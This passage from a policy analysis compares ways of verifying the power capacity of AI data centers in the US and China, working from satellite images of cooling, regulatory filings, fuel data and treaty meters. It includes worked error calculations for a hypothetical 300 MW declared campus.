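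Epoch AI has since published a detailed estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones. The northern buildings had so few cooling towers that they probably do not hold powerful AI chips. Four completed buildings in the other zones had dense cooling, and the model estimated their combined IT capacity at 286 MW.

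One image showed water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear because a satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. These details suggested that three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. A local government notice indicated that the fourth was complete by late September, and Epoch AI expects it to start in December.

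Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the four buildings only 216 MW, because it multiplies capacity by the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger district:

286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW.

The 70 MW difference therefore depends on a district-wide figure that no one can check by satellite, and Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier than others in the district.

Other Chinese estimates have even less support from documents. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another Inner Mongolian campus at 221 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* puts one in Hebei at 169 MW. Both pages cite images and models, but no permits or other regulatory filings. Where local governments have posted environmental assessments, the transformer sizes listed in them would be a useful check on such estimates.

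### When announcements and images disagree

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), compares company announcements with construction at two sites, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis and a data center that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each at Ajman, or 100 MW in total.

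| Date | Khazna's announcement | What images showed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Construction had begun (15th), and the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025 | An outline of the site and disturbed ground (14th) |
| April 2025 | The steel structures were complete (21st), and the first phase was due in December 2026 | Unfinished foundations (3rd) |
| August 2025 | None | Metal framing close to complete, with bare foundation at the eastern end (22nd) |
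| November 2025 | None | A roof well under way (13th) |

The first announcement was right about the start of work, but an analyst who relied on its opening date would have added 100 MW to the region's total more than a year too early. The claim about the steel was probably wrong too. The April image was taken 18 days before the announcement, so the images from May to August are better evidence. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

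Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the local utility for Colossus 1, published a map in July 2024 that marked an existing 8 MW substation and the site of a future 150 MW one. FAS saw a third substation about the same size as the second and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility had announced in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW, 142 MW of it through the new substation, and expected to receive another 150 MW that fall. FAS's inference was about right, but only because the utility had already published the capacity of a similar substation.

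The timing is less clear. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the extra power to November, based on the utility's forecast. There was still construction in the third substation's yard on October 19, and cables to the building first appear in an image from February 11, 2026, so the connection could have been made at any time between those dates.

FAS counted 12 gas turbines in the October image, down from 35 in the earlier aerial photographs, and concluded that xAI was now within its permit for 15. The image supports that conclusion for the day it was taken. FAS also found Epoch AI's cooling-based range for the site, about 200 to 500 MW, consistent with the expected 300 MW, but almost any plausible announced figure would have fallen within a range that wide.

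### Who originated the figure?

Agreement between two sources is persuasive only if they could have disagreed. In September 2026, Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, told investors that six of the eight buildings, representing 618 MW, were ready. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that 618 MW is six times the 103 MW per building that Crusoe, the campus's developer, had reported earlier. Oracle may simply have multiplied Crusoe's design figure by six, so its statement is useful evidence of how many buildings were ready but a weak check on the 103 MW figure.

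If two estimates each have a standard error of 30 MW and their errors are independent, their average has an error of

30 ÷ √2 ≈ 21 MW.

If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, because both estimates draw on much the same information, the error is

30 × √((1 + 0.9) ÷ 2) ≈ 29 MW,

and the second estimate has added almost nothing. Deliberate understatement is worse. An operator that wants to hide 100 MW will put the same false figure in its announcement, its permit application and its declaration, and finding all three doesn't make the figure any more likely to be true.

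xAI's second site offers a better test. In January 2026, Elon Musk was claiming 1 GW for Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's images showed cooling for only about 350 MW, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. By June the evidence was much closer together. The filing that SpaceX made before selling shares to the public implied about 830 MW of server power, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* adds 14% for other IT equipment to get 946 MW. The cooling suggested about 850 MW and the turbines about 900 MW. The company supplied the 946 MW, but outsiders could count the cooling units and turbines for themselves, so this agreement is worth more than Oracle's with Crusoe.

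The match between the estimate and the company's figure would be even stronger evidence if the analysts had not known that figure. An analyst who expects 946 MW may unintentionally choose a fan size or heat rate that gives a result close to it. An inspectorate could avoid this by having one team estimate a site's power before seeing the declaration.

Overlap between researchers is also easy to miss. The FAS study's author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite images and used Epoch's annotated pictures of Colossus 1, so the two organizations' descriptions of that site should not count as separate confirmations.

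Suppliers may also be less independent of their customers than they seem. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* uses figures from Solaris, a turbine supplier that had about 400 MW serving xAI and orders from xAI for 1,140 MW. Solaris reports to its own investors, but about 900 MW of that equipment was to belong to a joint venture in which xAI held 49.9%. By contrast, Cleanview used satellite images for its May 2026 count of about 59 turbines at Southaven, which was close to the number in court filings.

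It therefore helps to sort the evidence by who first produced the number, whatever kind of document it appears in:

| Origin of the figure | Examples | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The operator and its partners | Announcements, investor filings, connection requests, permit applications, survey answers | They may want to look large to investors and small to inspectors |
| Equipment suppliers | Turbine and transformer orders | They may share ownership, and equipment can move |
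| Utilities and pipeline companies | Electricity and gas meter readings | The state may own the company |
| Government inspectors | Measured PUE, site inspections | They may work for the state that made the declaration |
| Outside observers | Satellite images, aerial photographs | They may misidentify equipment or see an unusual day |
| An international inspectorate | Treaty meter readings | The host's utility installs the transformers |

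Comparing the records could reveal an ordinary mistake, or a company that had deceived its own government, even if the Chinese state can direct every party that supplied them.

Sources can also disagree for innocent reasons. The figures of 103 MW and 147 MW for Abilene describe the same building, but only the second includes cooling. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that the power capacities of the Stargate sites have not been reported consistently. An analyst should determine which of the five power figures each source gives before treating a gap as suspicious.

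### A declared campus of 300 MW

Suppose a host declares that a campus never draws more than 300 MW, averaged over a day and including on-site generation. On one day, a treaty meter on the grid feed reads 180 MW, with a standard error of 1 MW. The campus also has gas turbines, and its fuel flow implies that they generated 150 MW, with a standard error of 15 MW. If the site exported nothing and its batteries ended the day as full as they began, it used

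180 MW + 150 MW = 330 MW.

The errors come from different equipment, so they combine to

√(1² + 15²) ≈ 15 MW,

nearly all of it from the fuel. The total is 30 MW above the declaration, or two standard errors. If the campus had really used 300 MW, a result at least this high would occur by chance about 2.3% of the time. That is unusual enough to justify questions, but an inspectorate that made 600 such checks a year would get about 14 results like it even if every site was exactly at its limit.

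Repeating the measurement would not help much, because the uncertainty is mostly in the heat rate, which would be wrong by about the same amount every day. Suppose the inspectors had assumed 9,000 Btu per kWh but the turbines were small trailer-mounted ones that needed 11,000. The same gas would have generated

150 MW × 9,000 ÷ 11,000 ≈ 123 MW,

and the campus would have used 303 MW, which is within the error. The inspectors should therefore ask for the turbines' models and test results, and whether anything else on the site burns gas. They should also confirm that the fuel and electricity readings cover the same 24 hours.

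If the answers didn't settle the question, a temporary meter on the generators would. Ordinary metering equipment has an error of 0.47%, so the meter would measure 150 MW to within 0.7 MW and reduce the combined error to about 1.2 MW. An excess of 30 MW would then be about 25 standard errors, and the host could no longer attribute it to the fuel estimate.

The inspectorate could instead ignore any discrepancy below three standard errors, which would spare honest hosts most of the questions. But it would then question only readings above 345 MW, and would miss a campus that really used 330 MW about 84% of the time. Because an accusation has much more serious consequences than a question, it makes sense to set a low threshold for asking and a much higher one for alleging a breach.

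### The same campus without an agreement

Without an agreement, the 300 MW would be only an announced figure, and outsiders would have no meter reading to check it against. Suppose satellite images show enough cooling for 275 MW of computers. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the facility would draw 330 MW in total, the same as in the treaty example. The ranges below are meant to have about an 80% chance of containing the true value. The range for the treaty measurements is 330 MW plus or minus 19 MW, or 311 to 349 MW.

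If the campus is American, the analyst has other public records. Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 gives 236 to 462 MW from the cooling alone. Assume that a state docket gives a contracted capacity of 200 MW and that the site draws between half and all of it. Assume also that an interstate pipeline posts the gas deliveries and an air permit identifies the turbines, so the fuel estimate keeps its error of 15 MW. Its 80% range is 131 to 169 MW, and the two supplies together come to

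100 + 131 = 231 MW to 200 + 169 = 369 MW.

The two methods' ranges overlap between 236 and 369 MW. This range involves more judgment than the treaty range, and it depends on which records happen to be available. If the contract were redacted or the gas came from a local utility, the analyst would have only the cooling estimate.

If the campus is Chinese, the images are equally good but there is no docket or pipeline posting to narrow the range. The PUE is also less certain. Rystad Energy gives 1.2 as the limit for new projects at the national computing hubs, but that is normally an annual average, and the site's peak could be closer to Epoch AI's usual 1.4. The racks may be partly empty, as Epoch AI assumes at Horinger. At an American site, statements to investors often show when the chips arrived. The extremes are then

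275 ÷ 1.4 × 1.2 × 0.76 ≈ 179 MW and 275 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 539 MW.

If an environmental assessment listed three 180 MVA transformers, like those planned at Datong, the grid connection could supply at most 513 MW, which slightly lowers the top of the range. But that limit would not apply if the campus has a second substation or its own power plant.

| Evidence | Likely use | Width of range |
|---|---|---|
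| Treaty meter and fuel flow | 311 to 349 MW | 38 MW |
| Public records and images, American site | 236 to 369 MW | 133 MW |
| Images and one assessment, Chinese site | 179 to 513 MW | 334 MW |

Neither outside estimate could support a complaint about an excess of 30 MW. An analyst using only images of the cooling equipment would have to estimate at least 420 MW at the American site before the whole range lay above 300 MW. The figure for the Chinese site is about 553 MW, because the analyst must also allow for empty racks. Outsiders can therefore expect to detect a campus nearly twice its announced size, while inspectors with a meter on every supply could detect an excess of a few megawatts.

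### Every source against the five tests

| Source | Country | Does the site exist? | How much power? | How soon? | Independent of the operator? | Who may see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company announcements | US | Usually | Planned capacity | Years ahead, with optimistic dates | No | Anyone |
| | China | Sometimes | Planned capacity, often partial | Irregular | No | Anyone |
| Connection requests | US | Suggests a plan | Often about twice eventual use | Years ahead | No | Utility and grid operator, while the public sees totals |
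| | China | Suggests a plan | The developer's estimate | Before connection | No | Grid company and officials |
| Regulatory filings and surveys | US | Often | Planned load, and annual use mostly in totals | Before construction to over a year after use | Partly | Anyone, apart from redacted or confidential data |
| | China | Sometimes | Design power or transformer size | Usually before construction | Partly, after official review | Anyone who finds the notice |
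| Transmission readings | US | Yes, for the grid operator | Actual draw from the grid | Seconds | Yes | Utility and grid operator |
| | China | Yes, for the grid company | Actual draw from the grid | Seconds | Yes, but not of the state | Grid company and officials |
| Traces of on-site generation | US | Often | Capacity from permits, output from gas to about 10% | Permits before operation, some gas data daily | Partly | Anyone, with gaps for local and intrastate gas |
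| | China | Sometimes | Capacity from images or approvals | Before or during construction | Partly | Anyone for images, officials for fuel records |
| Cooling seen by satellite | US | Yes, for most large sites | Capacity, usually within a factor of 1.4 | During construction | Yes | Anyone who buys the images |
| | China | Yes, if analysts know where to look | Capacity, with fewer records to check it | During construction | Yes | Anyone who buys the images |
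| Treaty meter | Both | No, it covers only declared sites | Metered supply to about 0.5% | Minutes, or after an agreed delay | Yes, if its protections work | Inspectorate, on agreed terms |
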